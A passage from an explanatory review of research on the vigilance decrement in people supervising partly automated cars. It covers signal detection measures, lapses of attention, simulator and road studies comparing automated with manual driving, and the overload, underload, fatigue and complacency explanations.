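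The complaint about online testing is now much weaker. Claypoole, Neigel and colleagues (2018), in *Can vigilance tasks be administered online*, gave the same word task to 130 people in a laboratory. The same five researchers had written the critique, but their results matched the original when they used nonparametric and corrected measures. The complaint about the third kind of event still stands, because testing people in a laboratory doesn't address it.

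In the 2019 driving experiment, nine in ten false alarm scores were above zero, so the floor effect that worried Thomson and colleagues can't have directly affected most of the data. The weakness of A′ is a bigger threat to the driving result, and so is another problem that more false alarms would not solve.

### Moments of not watching at all

Signal detection theory assumes that the observer takes in every event. During a lapse, when a driver's eyes have closed or mind is elsewhere, the driver takes in nothing and usually does not respond. The formulas have no term for lapses, so a lapse changes the estimates of both the driver's caution and the driver's ability to tell the cars apart, even though it reflects neither.

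If the first invented driver's curves and cutoff stay the same but the driver lapses for 23% of the cars, hits fall from 88% to 68% and false alarms from 5% to 3.9%. The calculated d′ drops from 2.82 to 2.23, and c rises from 0.23 to 0.65. An experimenter would wrongly report a large loss of sensitivity and a conservative shift, when the lapses alone had changed both measures.

Gyles and colleagues explain why no formula based on hits and false alarms can solve this problem. The hit rate and false-alarm rate give only two numbers per period, but there are four unknowns: sensitivity, the cutoff, the lapse rate, and how often people guess "yes" when they have lapsed. One way to get the extra numbers needed is to vary how obvious the signal is.

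In a driving version, some cars might stand well back, others an inch over the line and others halfway across the lane. The experimenter would plot how often the driver pressed against how far each car stuck out, which normally gives an S-shaped curve. If a driver is more reluctant to press, the curve shifts sideways, because a car must stick out further before the driver responds. Poorer sensitivity makes the curve less steep. Lapses of attention lower its top, since an inattentive driver misses even a car halfway across the lane. Presses made by guessing raise its bottom.

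McCarley and Yamani (2021), in *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement*, compared such curves for the first and last parts of a visual task performed by 99 young adults. They found greater caution, more lapses and some loss of sensitivity. The loss of sensitivity partly supported the traditional view, but that finding did not hold up well in later studies. *Changes in Response Criterion and Lapse Rate as General Mechanisms*, a commentary on their paper, reanalysed data from 553 people who had performed a different task and proposed the two causes named in its title. Inman, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Bias and Lapses Control Vigilance Decrement but Not Sensitivity, Again*, registered their plan in advance so that they could not choose an analysis to suit the result. They attributed most of the decrement to the same two causes.

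The largest direct test, reported in the preprint *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement*, was designed to make a loss of sensitivity as likely as possible. In it, 356 people judged the distance between two small marks in flickering visual noise 40 times a minute. As the task went on, they became more cautious, lapsed more often and guessed "yes" less often, but the statistical comparison gave decisive evidence against a loss of sensitivity. The preprint attributes an earlier study's apparent loss to a badly specified model.

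Skinner, Cook and colleagues (2026) found a similar result with a different method in *Criterion shifts, not declines in sensitivity, characterize the vigilance decrement*. They showed people a stream of images, one in ten of which stayed on the screen slightly longer. Participants had to answer "short" or "long" for every image, so the researchers could distinguish failures to respond (omissions) from judgments that an image was short. The criterion rose over time, while d′ showed no significant change. Omissions also became more common, but they did not account for the shift in the criterion.

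These studies make a general loss of sensitivity unlikely, at least in short tasks at a computer. None of them involved driving, and watching a foggy road for 40 minutes may tire people in ways that judging small marks does not. Still, a fall in A′ cannot show that drivers at Texas Tech lost sensitivity, because caution and lapses of attention would also have lowered it. The dispute is about why drivers missed more hazards and doesn't affect the finding that they did.

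### The same miss with different consequences

The two explanations call for different remedies. If sensitivity falls, even a driver who is watching the road and trying hard will struggle to tell a dangerous car from a safe one. Telling that driver to react at the least suspicion would catch more hazards but also cause more needless braking. If the driver has instead become more reluctant to respond, they can still tell dangerous cars from safe ones, and a reminder that hazards are likely on the next stretch of road might be enough to make them respond on less evidence.

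Neither change would matter much for an obvious hazard. Suppose a lorry stopped across the lane gives evidence five standard deviations above that of an ordinary scene. The first invented driver would have a 99.96% chance of responding to it with the original cutoff and a 99.8% chance with the more cautious one. The extra caution lowers the chance by less than a fifth of a percentage point, compared with 10 points for a car slightly over the line. If sensitivity to the lorry also fell by a tenth, as the invented driver's did, the chance would still be about 99%. These figures assume that the driver doesn't wait for the car to brake first.

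Lapses are more dangerous, because a driver who isn't paying attention misses a lorry as easily as a badly parked car. The danger depends on how long they last. A one-second lapse is long enough to miss a stopped car in the simulator, but it would still leave a driver time to brake for a lorry visible from far off. In a 30-second lapse at 60 miles an hour, the car travels half a mile. We can't tell from the Texas Tech data whether short or long lapses are more common, because the dangerous cars came so far apart that a driver could stop paying attention and recover between them without affecting the score.

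## Comparing automated with manual driving over the same time

Manual drivers tire too, so experimenters can attribute a decline to automation only if they compare people doing the same task for the same time in both modes. Two simulator studies did this by having drivers judge whether cars stopped at the roadside were hazards. At Texas Tech, drivers detected fewer hazards over time in both modes, but only those supervising automation became measurably worse at telling hazards from harmless cars. In the German study, drivers in both modes judged nearly every car correctly for an hour, although they showed more signs of fatigue under automation. These results offer some evidence that watchfulness declines faster under automation, but they don't establish that misses increase faster.

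### An immediate cost and a growing cost

In *Mind the road*, Scanlon, Küppers and colleagues (2025) found that people got worse at keeping to the centre of the lane over an hour of manually steering a simulated car. The typical deviation rose from 53 centimetres in the first ten minutes to 62 in the last ten.

Besides this ordinary decline, automation could lower attention as soon as the driver switches it on, or it could make attention fall faster as the drive continues. The table shows invented detection rates for each case.

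| Invented case | First ten minutes | Last ten minutes | Loss over the drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual driving | 90% | 80% | 10 points |
| Automation with an immediate cost | 80% | 70% | 10 points |
| Automation with a growing cost | 90% | 70% | 20 points |
| Automation with both | 80% | 60% | 20 points |

Limiting the time under automation helps a driver only if automation's effect on hazard detection grows over time. If the full effect is immediate, a ten-minute trip is as risky per mile as the last ten minutes of an hour-long one, apart from the decline that manual drivers also suffer.

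Short drives in both modes are enough to show whether drivers immediately miss more hazards under automation, provided the order of the modes varies between participants. Showing that the effect grows requires long drives in both modes, with detection scored at intervals. The experimenter then tests whether detection falls more under automation than in manual driving, which statisticians call an interaction between mode and time. Testing each mode separately is not enough. If detection fell by 12 points under automation (p = .04) and by 10 points in manual driving (p = .06), only the first fall would count as significant, but the two-point difference between them could easily be chance.

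Measuring detection in percentages can also create an apparent interaction between driving mode and time. Suppose the share of hazards detected falls from 95% to 90% for manual drivers and from 80% to 68% for drivers under automation. The second drop is more than twice as large in percentage points, but on the bell curve of signal detection theory both are a shift of about 0.36 standard deviations. The same shift changes a percentage less when the percentage is close to 100.

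### The Texas Tech comparison

Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton (2024), in *Driver Vigilance Decrement is More Severe During Automated Driving than Manual Driving*, added the comparison with manual driving that their earlier experiments lacked. Drivers did a 40-minute hazard detection task in a simulator, responding with a button on the steering wheel. The task was the same in automated and manual driving. According to Scanlon and colleagues, the share of hazards detected fell over time in both modes. Under automation, sensitivity also fell and false alarms became more common, but neither changed significantly in manual driving.

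The rise in false alarms makes this better evidence of poorer discrimination than the 2019 experiment provided. If drivers had only become more reluctant to press, false alarms would have fallen. Lapses of attention would also have lowered them, unless drivers pressed at random when they had not been watching. When hits fall and false alarms rise, any reasonable measure of sensitivity falls. If the invented driver from the last section had gone from 88% hits and 5% false alarms to 68% and 7%, d′ would have dropped from 2.82 to 1.94.

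But when the Texas Tech team tested people under automation, false alarms stayed level over the drive in the 2018 experiment, fell in the 2019 one and rose in the 2024 comparison, although all the drives lasted 40 minutes and the tasks were similar. The rise could therefore come from something particular to the 2024 experiment, such as late presses. If a driver responds to a hazard so slowly that the next car has already appeared, a computer may record both a miss and a false alarm.

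Since hits fell over the manual drive, either sensitivity or the false alarm rate must also have dropped somewhat, but by too little for the test to detect. The two modes therefore differ in degree, and the relevant test is the interaction between driving mode and time.

Lee, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026), in *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, report that the decline in the Texas Tech comparison was significantly larger under automation. They describe the difference in terms of false alarms and discrimination, not a faster rise in misses. The finding supports the view that automation worsens performance more the longer it runs, but missed hazards may not account for most of the extra decline. Neither they nor Scanlon and colleagues say how much larger the decline was.

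Lee and colleagues add that performance over the whole drive did not differ significantly between the modes. If the averages were really equal, a steeper decline under automation would mean that drivers using automation started out better than the manual drivers and ended up worse. This is plausible, because drivers who don't have to steer can pay more attention to the roadside, at least for a while. The non-significant difference doesn't prove that the averages were equal, but it provides no evidence that automation worsened performance right away.

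### Two one-hour drives at night

Scanlon and colleagues adapted the Texas Tech task and had the same 28 people do it for an hour each in automated and manual driving. This design solves half of the comparison problem, because differences between people can't be mistaken for differences between modes. The participants were 20 to 60 years old, but their average age was under 27.

Participants drove at night at 80 kilometres an hour and could see only 80 to 100 metres ahead. White cars appeared on the right-hand side every four to six seconds, and 12 to 15% of them stuck out slightly into the lane. Participants pressed a button on the steering wheel when they noticed one of these. In the manual drive, gusts of wind came every 12 to 15 seconds and could push the car more than a metre sideways, so participants had to keep steering. In the automated drive, the system countered the wind.

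Accuracy averaged 98.9% in manual driving and 98.8% under automation. Scanlon and colleagues considered accuracy unsuitable for comparing the modes because participants made so few errors. Overall, response times did not differ significantly between the modes or change significantly over time, but the interaction between mode and time just reached significance (p = .047). Under automation, participants responded faster than in manual driving during the first 20 minutes and then slowed to about the manual level.

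In that pattern, drivers under automation compared less well with manual drivers as time went on, but they only lost an early advantage and did not fall behind. The evidence for it is weak. The modes did not differ significantly in any single ten-minute period after correction for multiple comparisons, and the researchers tested a series of measures, so one result this close to the .05 limit could easily arise by chance.

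The signs of fatigue were much clearer. Participants' eyes were more closed under automation in every ten-minute period, including the first. The researchers' index of eye closure rose from 0.05 to 0.11 over the automated hour and from 0.019 to 0.034 over the manual one. The absolute increase was four times as large under automation, but the index roughly doubled in both modes, so whether automation made the increase steeper depends on whether one compares absolute or relative increases. The gap between the modes also shrank in the fourth and fifth periods before widening again in the last, so the evidence is stronger for an immediate difference than for a growing one.

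Recordings of brain activity (EEG) gave a similar result. Alpha waves (8 to 12 cycles a second) tend to strengthen when people are tired or pay less attention to their surroundings. Alpha power, measured with a standard electrode cap, was 1.9 decibels higher under automation than in manual driving, and it rose by 1.3 decibels from the first ten minutes to the last. The difference between the modes was larger than the rise over an hour of driving, and it did not grow significantly with time.

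Beta and theta waves were also stronger under automation, but these are harder to interpret. Scanlon and colleagues cite earlier work linking beta waves to both mental effort and low vigilance, and theta waves to both workload and fatigue. However, heart rate variability, which tends to increase during long vigilance tasks, rose significantly over the manual drive but not over the automated one.

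Participants rated the workload of the automated drive at 7.0 on a scale from 0 to 20, against 8.2 for the manual drive. The lower rating doesn't necessarily mean that automation is safer. Vasta and Biondi (2025) point out in *Effect of partially automated driving on mental workload* that workload can harm vigilance by being too low as well as too high. Participants did not rate themselves as significantly sleepier after automated driving than after manual driving, even though measurements of their eyes differed between the two. Scanlon and colleagues suggest that they may not have been fully aware of their drowsiness.

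The design could have hidden an effect of automation that grew over time. Participants had a break of only about four minutes between the two drives, so half of the automated drives and half of the manual ones began after an hour at the wheel. On a separate reaction test, participants slowed from 307 to 323 milliseconds after the first drive and did not slow further after the second. If most of the decline had already happened in the first hour, performance would decline little during the second drive in either mode, and averaging the first and second drives would make any difference between the modes in the rate of decline harder to detect.

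Even in the manual drive, the simulator controlled the speed, so participants only steered, as they would with cruise control. This makes the two conditions more alike than ordinary driving and Level 2 supervision. But the wind made steering harder than on a calm day, and participants who hit a parked car heard a crash. They therefore had a reason to look at badly parked cars that they did not have when the automation was steering.

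### A third of a second against three and a half

The results might differ because the German drivers had far longer to look at each car. The table compares their task with the 2019 Texas Tech task.

| | Texas Tech, 2019 | Scanlon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Length of drive | 40 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Time each car was in view | 0.325 seconds | 3.5 seconds |
| Distance travelled in that time | 9 metres | 78 metres |
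| Cars per minute | 15 or 30 | 10 to 15 |
| Share of dangerous cars | 5.33% | 12 to 15% |
| Share in practice | 10% | 20% |

The Texas Tech team has since lengthened the view, so the gap may be narrower in the 2024 comparison. Scanlon and colleagues attribute their weaker results to an easier task. They note that other driving studies with easy tasks also found no slowing over time, in one case despite physical signs of fatigue.

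The length of time a car is in view could affect how often drivers miss it. Suppose a driver spends 10% of the time in lapses and misses a car only if a lapse covers the whole time it is in view. If each lapse lasts L seconds, with one every 10L seconds, and a car is in view for v seconds, the chance of missing it is (L − v)/(10L), or zero if v is longer than L.

| Length of each lapse | Misses with 0.325 seconds in view | Misses with 3.5 seconds in view |
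|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 8.4% | 0% |
| 10 seconds | 9.7% | 6.5% |
| 30 seconds | 9.9% | 8.8% |

If lapses in attention last two seconds, the driver with the longer view catches every hazard, even if the number of lapses doubles over the drive. If they last 30 seconds, the longer view hardly helps. The difference in viewing time could therefore explain why one task showed a clear decline and the other did not, but only if most lapses are short. The high scores in the German study suggest that they are, and that drivers seldom stopped watching for much longer than 3.5 seconds, even when their eyelids drooped. Such drivers would probably notice a broken-down van that is visible from far off, but they could still miss a pedestrian who steps out from behind it.

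The studies differ in more than viewing time. Hazards were more than twice as common in the German task, which should keep people readier to respond, and the cars came more slowly on average than in either Texas Tech condition. An experimenter could separate these factors by varying only the viewing time, in both automated and manual driving. Performance can decline even on an easy task, since Mishler and Chen's students also began close to 100% but got measurably worse.

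Average accuracy can be near 100% even when a driver misses a larger share of the hazards, because most of the cars were not dangerous. At one car every five seconds, a participant met about 720 cars in an hour, of which roughly 97 were dangerous. If the accuracy figure counts correct decisions about all cars, a participant who never pressed the button would have scored at least 85%, and an average of 98.8% means about nine errors an hour. If all nine were misses, the participant would have detected only 91% of the hazards. If all nine misses fell in the last 20 minutes, when about 32 hazards appeared, the participant would have missed more than a quarter of those. Nothing suggests that this happened, but an hourly average can't rule it out.

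The average also hides differences between people. Nobody can score above 100%, so a standard deviation of 2.7 points around a mean of 98.8% is possible only if at least one participant scored 93% or less under automation. By the same reasoning, at least one scored about 95.5% or less in the manual drive. One low score is not enough to compare the modes, but it does show that not everyone scored close to the ceiling.

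Finally, a correct response could come too late to be useful. Response times in this task were typically between 0.5 and 2.5 seconds. A driver who pressed after 2.5 seconds had one second left before reaching the parked car, or about 22 metres at that speed. That might be enough to swerve but not to stop, yet the press counts the same in the accuracy score as one made two seconds earlier.

### What changes in the first five minutes

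Evidence that automation reduces drivers' attention from the start comes mainly from short drives. In *Reduced Attention Allocation during Short Periods of Partially Automated Driving* (Solís-Marcos, Galvao-Carmona and Kircher, 2017), 20 young adults made six simulated drives of about five minutes each, three manual and three partly automated, at different speeds. The order was random, except that nobody had three automated drives in a row. Participants heard a tone every second and pressed a button when it was high-pitched, which was one time in five.

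The researchers measured the P3, a peak in the brain's electrical response about a third of a second after a tone. The P3 is usually larger when people devote more attention to working out what they heard. It was smaller during automated than manual driving (p < .05). An earlier peak, the N1, which reflects the first perception of the sound, did not differ. Passive fatigue is unlikely to explain the smaller P3 after only five minutes, and participants felt no sleepier under automation.

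This result is the opposite of what we would expect if attention were a fixed quantity. Participants rated automated driving as less demanding, so they should have had more attention left for the tones. Solís-Marcos and colleagues suggest that their capacity for attention had shrunk to fit the easier task, or that they were making less effort.

The P3 also became smaller from the first drive to the last, with the two modes pooled. This doesn't show that automation's harmful effect grew over time. The modes alternated in a random order, so the researchers could test the effects of time and of mode, but the drives were too short to compare a long automated stretch with a long manual one.

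The reduced P3 had no visible effect on performance. Participants responded correctly to over 98% of the tones in every condition and about equally fast, so this task had a ceiling problem too. The tones were also not hazards, and a driver who ignored them as far as possible to concentrate on supervising the car would also have a smaller P3 but would be safer as a result.

Other recordings differ in the direction of the effect. In *From Driver to Supervisor*, Figalová, Bieg and colleagues (2023) tested 30 people in a prototype car on a test track and found a larger response to unexpected sounds in manual driving than in automated driving. But they cite simulator work by Van der Heiden and colleagues (2018) in which the response was smaller in manual driving. Scanlon and colleagues had also planned to compare brain responses to the parked cars, but they found no significant differences between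 the modes or over time and dropped that part of the study. This null result deserves some weight because the parked cars were more like real hazards than any tone.

A better test of any immediate harm from automation would measure how drivers respond to hazards. Lee and colleagues came closer to this by testing 48 drivers, aged 25 to 63, in a full-size car inside a moving simulator. Each person made four drives through a town at 30 miles an hour, two manual and two with hands-off Level 2 automation, in daylight and after dark. Each drive included six events. In three, a pedestrian or an oncoming car crossed the driver's path, and in the other three it stopped short. As in the Texas Tech experiments, the researchers told participants that the automation could not detect the hazards.

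Most people driving manually reacted before a potential hazard became an actual one, whereas under automation they tended to react only afterwards. This difference matters more for safety than a change in the P3, and it appeared even though the drivers knew they were the only protection against a collision.

It may still be a poor measure of how well they were watching. A manual driver who sees a pedestrian approaching the kerb can just ease off the accelerator. Supervising drivers had to brake, steer or press a button, which switched the automation off, and they had been told to keep it on as much as possible. A supervising driver who noticed the pedestrian just as early might therefore have waited to see whether action was necessary.

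## Finding the cause: overload, underload, sleepiness or misplaced trust

Researchers disagree about why people who supervise an automated car miss more hazards as a drive goes on. Some think watching is hard work that wears attention out, while others think it is too dull to hold attention. Drivers may also grow sleepy, or stop checking because the car has worked well so far. The evidence favours dullness over hard work, though not decisively. In one experiment, answering a few general-knowledge questions lessened the decline. If watching had worn people out, the extra work should have made it worse. Misplaced trust can't explain the decline in the stopped-car experiments, because the participants knew the automation could not detect the hazards. It may well add to the misses in real cars, though.

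### Four explanations and how they could fail

Overload theory holds that attention draws on limited mental resources, and that continuous watching drains them faster than the driver can restore them. If so, detection should fall more steeply when watching is harder, and any additional task should make the fall worse.

According to underload theory, drivers miss hazards because they get bored. An uneventful road gives them little to do, so their arousal drops or their minds wander. If the theory is right, an extra task should help, provided it doesn't take their eyes off the road.

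Passive fatigue is tiredness from having too little to do. Desmond and Hancock (2001), in *Active and passive fatigue states*, contrasted it with active fatigue, which comes from making continuous adjustments, such as when steering in a crosswind. They expected passive fatigue to develop over several hours, much longer than most simulator drives last. Sleepiness from a short night has a different cause, but like passive fatigue it makes the eyelids droop and strengthens the brain's alpha waves.

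These explanations overlap. Chong and Baldwin (2021) note in *The Origins of Passive, Active, and Sleep-Related Fatigue* that some researchers use underload to explain passive fatigue and overload to explain active fatigue, so a tired driver could suffer from both. Complacency is easier to separate because it depends on what the driver has learned about the car.

| Explanation | What changes during the drive | What would count against it |
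|---|---|---|
| Overload | Continuous effort drains attention | Harder watching does not steepen the decline, or an extra task lessens it |
| Underload | Attention drifts to other things | Extra activity does not lessen the decline |
| Passive fatigue or sleepiness | Alertness falls | Detection falls while eyes and brain activity show full alertness |
| Complacency | The driver learns to rely on the car | Detection falls just as much when the driver knows that the car can't detect the hazard |

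### Whether harder watching steepens the decline

The 2019 Texas Tech experiment tested overload theory by making the monitoring task harder. Drivers detected fewer hazards overall, but their detection did not decline significantly faster, which neither confirms nor refutes the theory. Detection fell by 14 percentage points more in the hardest condition than in the easiest. With 15 drivers in each condition, the standard error of that gap is about 6.5 points, and larger if individual drivers decline by different amounts. A gap of about two standard errors would be suggestive if the researchers had planned only that comparison, but this one is the largest difference among four conditions, so it is more likely to be due to chance.

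Overload theory has better support outside driving. Mishler and Chen describe two studies by Helton and Russell in which people watched for the letter O among Ds and reversed Ds. Their performance declined more steeply when they also had to remember words or positions. If the memory task had merely distracted them, they should have done worse from the start without declining faster, so the result fits the idea that mental resources run down during the task.

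It is unclear what drains, because "cognitive resources" still has no agreed definition after decades of research, as Chong and Baldwin point out. The brain uses nearly the same amount of energy whether a person is working on a task or resting, and local blood flow changes by 5% or less, so attention probably does not run out the way fuel does. Chong and Baldwin suggest instead that connections between nerve cells strengthen during waking activity until sleep brings them back into balance. That might explain exhaustion at the end of a day, but Mackworth's observers recovered after half an hour's rest without sleeping.

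Overload theory also has difficulty explaining the effects of motivation. Chong and Baldwin cite an experiment in which people rewarded for good performance did better on a vigilance task and stayed engaged for longer. Mackworth's telephone message had a similar effect. If the task had used up people's attention, neither a reward nor a telephone message should have restored it. A supporter of the theory can reply that people keep some attention in reserve and use it when rewarded, but then almost any result would fit the theory.

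### Eight questions in 45 minutes

Mishler and Chen tested the two theories against each other in *Boring but Demanding*, the video experiment in which 117 students watched for oncoming vehicles that crossed the centre line. They told the students they were helping to train an automated vehicle, and gave them five seconds to respond to each hazard. They randomly assigned each student to one of three groups.

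Students in the control group only watched for hazards. The other two groups also heard eight recorded questions at irregular times, never during a hazard, and answered yes or no aloud. One group heard easy general-knowledge questions, such as whether January is the first month of the year. The other heard questions about the road, such as whether the current speed limit was 55 miles an hour, and had to look for the answer on the right-hand side of the scene.

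If underload causes the decline, both kinds of question should help, and the driving questions should help more because they engage people with the road. If overload causes the decline, both kinds should make it worse, and the driving questions should do so more because they require vision, which the students also needed to spot hazards.

The table gives the averages for all three groups together. A higher B″D means greater reluctance to respond.

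| | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter | Last quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazards detected | 98.7% | 96.6% | 93.4% | 93.8% |
| Response time | 1,028 ms | 1,051 ms | 1,115 ms | 1,114 ms |
| Sensitivity (A′) | 0.991 | 0.981 | 0.973 | 0.978 |
| Response bias (B″D) | −0.05 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.11 |

Neither theory predicted how the groups would differ. Over the whole drive, students who answered general-knowledge questions detected 98.0% of the 68 hazards, missing about 1.4 each. The control and driving-question groups each detected 94.5%, missing about 3.7 per person. Detection in these two groups fell from the first quarter to the second and again from the second to the third, while in the general-knowledge group it fell only from the first to the second. The groups' declines differed significantly, but not by a wide margin (p = .031).

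The benefit did not extend to speed. All three groups slowed over the drive, and the slowing did not differ significantly between them.

Mishler and Chen conclude that depletion and disengagement both cause the decline. They argue that both kinds of question made the students more engaged, but that the driving questions also used up visual attention, which cancelled out the benefit. This is possible, but the same explanation would have fitted if the driving-question group had done better or worse than the control group, depending on which effect was larger. It also requires the two effects to be almost exactly equal, since the groups' detection rates were 94.53% and 94.54%.

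The driving questions may have failed to help for simpler reasons. A question about a speed limit may keep a bored person's mind on the same dull road, while one about the calendar gives them something else to think about. Or the driving questions may just not have been interesting enough. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because the questions differed both in subject and in whether the students had to look for the answer. Asking driving questions that need no looking, such as what a flashing amber light means, would show which difference mattered.

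The researchers also use signal detection theory, taking the fall in sensitivity as a sign of depletion and the growing reluctance to respond as a sign of disengagement. The fall in sensitivity is weak evidence because A′, the measure of sensitivity, can drop when people have only become more cautious. The questions also had a clearer effect on caution. The groups differed significantly in how their response bias changed over time (p = .045), but not in how their sensitivity changed (p = .114). The difference in p-values doesn't prove that the questions had no effect on sensitivity, but the evidence for disengagement is stronger than the evidence for depletion.

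The students' questionnaire results were also mixed. Distress rose by 0.44 standard deviations over the drive and engagement fell by 0.73, with no significant differences between the groups. Mishler and Chen link the distress to high demands. But in the German comparison by Scanlon and colleagues, distress rose about as much after an hour of manual driving as after an hour of automation, so a rise in distress doesn't specifically show that supervising automation overloads drivers. The dullness of the 45-minute task could also explain the students' distress.

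The result is hard to reconcile with simple overload theory, since students with more to do declined less. But eight easy questions add little work. At five seconds each, they would take up 40 seconds of a 45-minute drive, so a supporter of the theory could say that they were too few to tire the students and acted as short rests. The driving questions should then have been restful too, unless having to look for the answers made them less so.

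Thomson, Besner and Smilek proposed a theory in 2015 that combines the two ideas. They suggest that mind wandering uses the same attention as the task. As people withdraw from a dull or demanding task, more of their attention goes to their own thoughts, leaving less for the task. Mishler and Chen find this theory attractive because an occasional question could interrupt mind wandering. However, they did not measure mind wandering directly, and their engagement questionnaire covered more than mind wandering.

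### Wandering minds and heavy eyelids

Drivers' minds wander more as an automated drive goes on. In *Vigilance Decrement and Passive Fatigue Caused by Monotony in Automated Driving* (Körber, Cingel and colleagues, 2015), 20 people supervised a partly automated car on a simulated six-lane highway for 42.5 minutes. They reported more mind wandering after the last five minutes than after the first five. Their blinks and pupil diameter also changed significantly over time.

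The drivers listened to a series of tones and responded to only one kind. Their responses did not slow significantly. Chong and Baldwin describe a general trend towards slower reactions, which a study of 20 people could easily fail to confirm even if it was real. The tones may also have helped the drivers stay alert. The experiment shows that the drivers' mental state changed, but not whether they would have missed more stopped cars.

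It also can't distinguish passive fatigue from mind wandering. *Underload on the Road* notes that in this experiment the eye changes that the researchers attributed to passive fatigue coincided with more reported mind wandering. Across the research, experimenters have attributed longer blinks, stronger alpha waves and smaller brain responses to tones to fatigue in some studies and to mind wandering in others.

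Heart rate may be an exception. Outside driving, researchers have found a higher heart rate when people's minds wander, but several studies of automated driving found a lower heart rate. That suggests fatigue, although a daydreaming driver can also be tired.

Pupil size should also be informative, because it reflects the activity of the locus coeruleus, a small brainstem structure that regulates arousal. According to Chong and Baldwin, people concentrate best when its baseline activity is moderate and are easily distracted when it is too low or too high. In Körber and colleagues' study, the drivers' pupils shrank, which suggests that the activity was too low. But elsewhere Chong and Baldwin associate low arousal with high baseline activity, which should enlarge the pupils. Their theory is therefore difficult to test by measuring pupils, because it allows them to either shrink or grow.

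*Active and Passive Fatigue in Simulated Driving* (Saxby, Matthews and colleagues, 2013) compared the two kinds of fatigue directly. The first study used questionnaires to track the mental state of 108 people in drives of 10, 30 or 50 minutes. In the second, 168 people drove for 10 or 30 minutes and faced one emergency, when a parked van pulled out in front of them. According to the abstract, only passive fatigue made drivers slower to brake and steer, and it made a crash more likely. It did not affect a separate measure of how well they controlled the car.

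This is good evidence that too little work can be more dangerous than too much, and it comes from a larger sample than most studies in the field. If effort were the main cause of slow reactions, the people with active fatigue should have slowed too. But *Underload on the Road* reports that drivers in the automated condition had to take control of the car before they could avoid the van. Even an alert driver needs time to do that, so some of the delay may have nothing to do with fatigue, and a driver who braked late may still have seen the van at once.

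Sleepiness can develop within the same half-hour. The Association for Psychological Science's *How Monotony Promotes Sleepiness in Self-Driving Vehicles* describes a simulator study in which trained observers looked for signs of fatigue. Half of the people who had slept five hours or less were moderately fatigued after 20 minutes in the automated car. When driving manually, sleep-deprived people took 45 to 50 minutes to reach that level. People who had slept about eight hours also showed medium to high fatigue within 35 minutes in the automated car, while rested manual drivers showed almost none.

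Too little sleep makes fatigue appear sooner, but it can't be the whole cause, because the rested drivers also became fatigued. The observers' judgments may exaggerate the contrast, since a person with nothing to do can look more tired than one who is steering. When Scanlon and colleagues' participants rated their own sleepiness, the difference between the modes was much smaller. Their average rating on a seven-point scale rose from 2.6 before driving to 4.7 after an hour of automation and 4.3 after an hour of manual driving, so most of the increase occurred in both modes.

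Drivers who become less alert do not necessarily miss hazards. In that experiment, drivers' eyes closed more under automation, yet they still judged nearly 99% of the parked cars correctly. Passive fatigue therefore more plausibly causes drivers to react late or miss something briefly visible than to overlook a hazard that stays in view for several seconds. No one has shown that it explains the misses in the Texas Tech task.

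Another test of boredom's role is whether people who bore easily do worse. In *Vigilance, boredom proneness and detection time of a malfunction*, Korber, Schneider and Zimmermann examined whether boredom proneness predicted how soon 23 drivers noticed that the automation had failed. *Drowsiness in Conditional Automation* (Gonçalves, Happee and Bengler, 2016) cites research, probably the same study, in which boredom proneness had no significant effect on event detection during a 25-minute drive. This is weak evidence against underload theory, because a small sample could miss a real difference and a monotonous highway may bore almost everyone.

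### Light or heavy work on a real road

If supervising automation overloads drivers, it should take up more of their attention than driving manually does. Stapel, Mullakkal-Babu and Happee measured this in a Tesla Model S on Dutch highways (*Automated driving reduces perceived workload, but monitoring causes higher cognitive load*, 2019). Eight of the 16 participants were Tesla owners who had used Autopilot, and the other eight had never used driving automation. Each participant drove manually and with Autopilot, both on Amsterdam's busy ring road and on a straight, quiet highway.

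The researchers measured workload in two ways. After each drive, the participants filled in the NASA questionnaire, here scored from 0 to 100%. During part of the drive, they heard a tone every three to five seconds and pressed a button strapped to one finger. A slow response suggests the driving or supervising is taking up attention. The table gives the averages for participants with complete data.

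| | Rated workload, manual | Rated workload, Autopilot | Response time, manual | Response time, Autopilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owners, busy road | 48% | 24% | 491 ms | 548 ms |
| Owners, quiet road | 32% | 10% | 386 ms | 379 ms |
| Newcomers, busy road | 43% | 43% | 460 ms | 532 ms |
| Newcomers, quiet road | 30% | 25% | 420 ms | 451 ms |

Owners felt that Autopilot greatly reduced their workload, while newcomers felt little difference. Yet drivers responded to the tones an average of 38 milliseconds more slowly with Autopilot, and this slowdown did not differ significantly between the groups. Stapel and colleagues conclude that supervising the automation attentively is slightly harder than driving, and that experienced users underestimate the effort it takes.

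The researchers rejected underload as an explanation for the slower responses. Participants did not feel sleepier with Autopilot, and their responses did not slow over time. The difference between the modes was also larger on the busy road (64 milliseconds) than on the quiet one (13 milliseconds), whereas boredom should slow drivers more on the quiet road. This contrast between the roads fell just short of significance (p = .065).

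This is a reasonable reading for the conditions the researchers tested, which were very different from a long drive alone. Participants used Autopilot for about ten minutes at a time and answered questions in between. A safety instructor sat beside them and was free to chat, and the researchers repeatedly reminded them to stay attentive. The tones themselves may have kept them alert, and the response times come from only 14 people. The results show how much work supervision takes when drivers do it properly, but they are little help in predicting what happens after 40 minutes on an empty road. The gap of 13 milliseconds gives little reason to suspect overload there.

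Workload ratings vary across other road tests. Stapel and colleagues cite a test by Banks and Stanton in which newcomers to a prototype car rated their workload at 42% with automation and 27% without. Those drivers also had to carry out three steering manoeuvres and answer an interviewer, and they had trouble with the automation. In a test by Heikoop and colleagues, professional drivers in a Tesla followed another car along a highway and rated their workload at only 19% on average, with ratings falling as the trip went on. They also reported feeling less engaged afterwards. Supervision seems to be hard work only when the car is unfamiliar or the traffic is heavy.

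*Underload on the Road* describes a longer road test, in which 22 people drove on a highway and pressed a button whenever they felt a vibration. They responded more slowly with automation than in manual driving, and more slowly still in the second half of the automated session. Their heart rate was also lower with automation, which fits underload better than overload. As in the Dutch study, though, the test measured responses to an artificial signal.

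### Checking less after a good record

The classic evidence for complacency comes from aviation research. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had people use a simple flight simulation in four half-hour sessions. The participants performed a tracking task and managed the fuel by hand while automation monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. They also had to catch the malfunctions that the automation missed.

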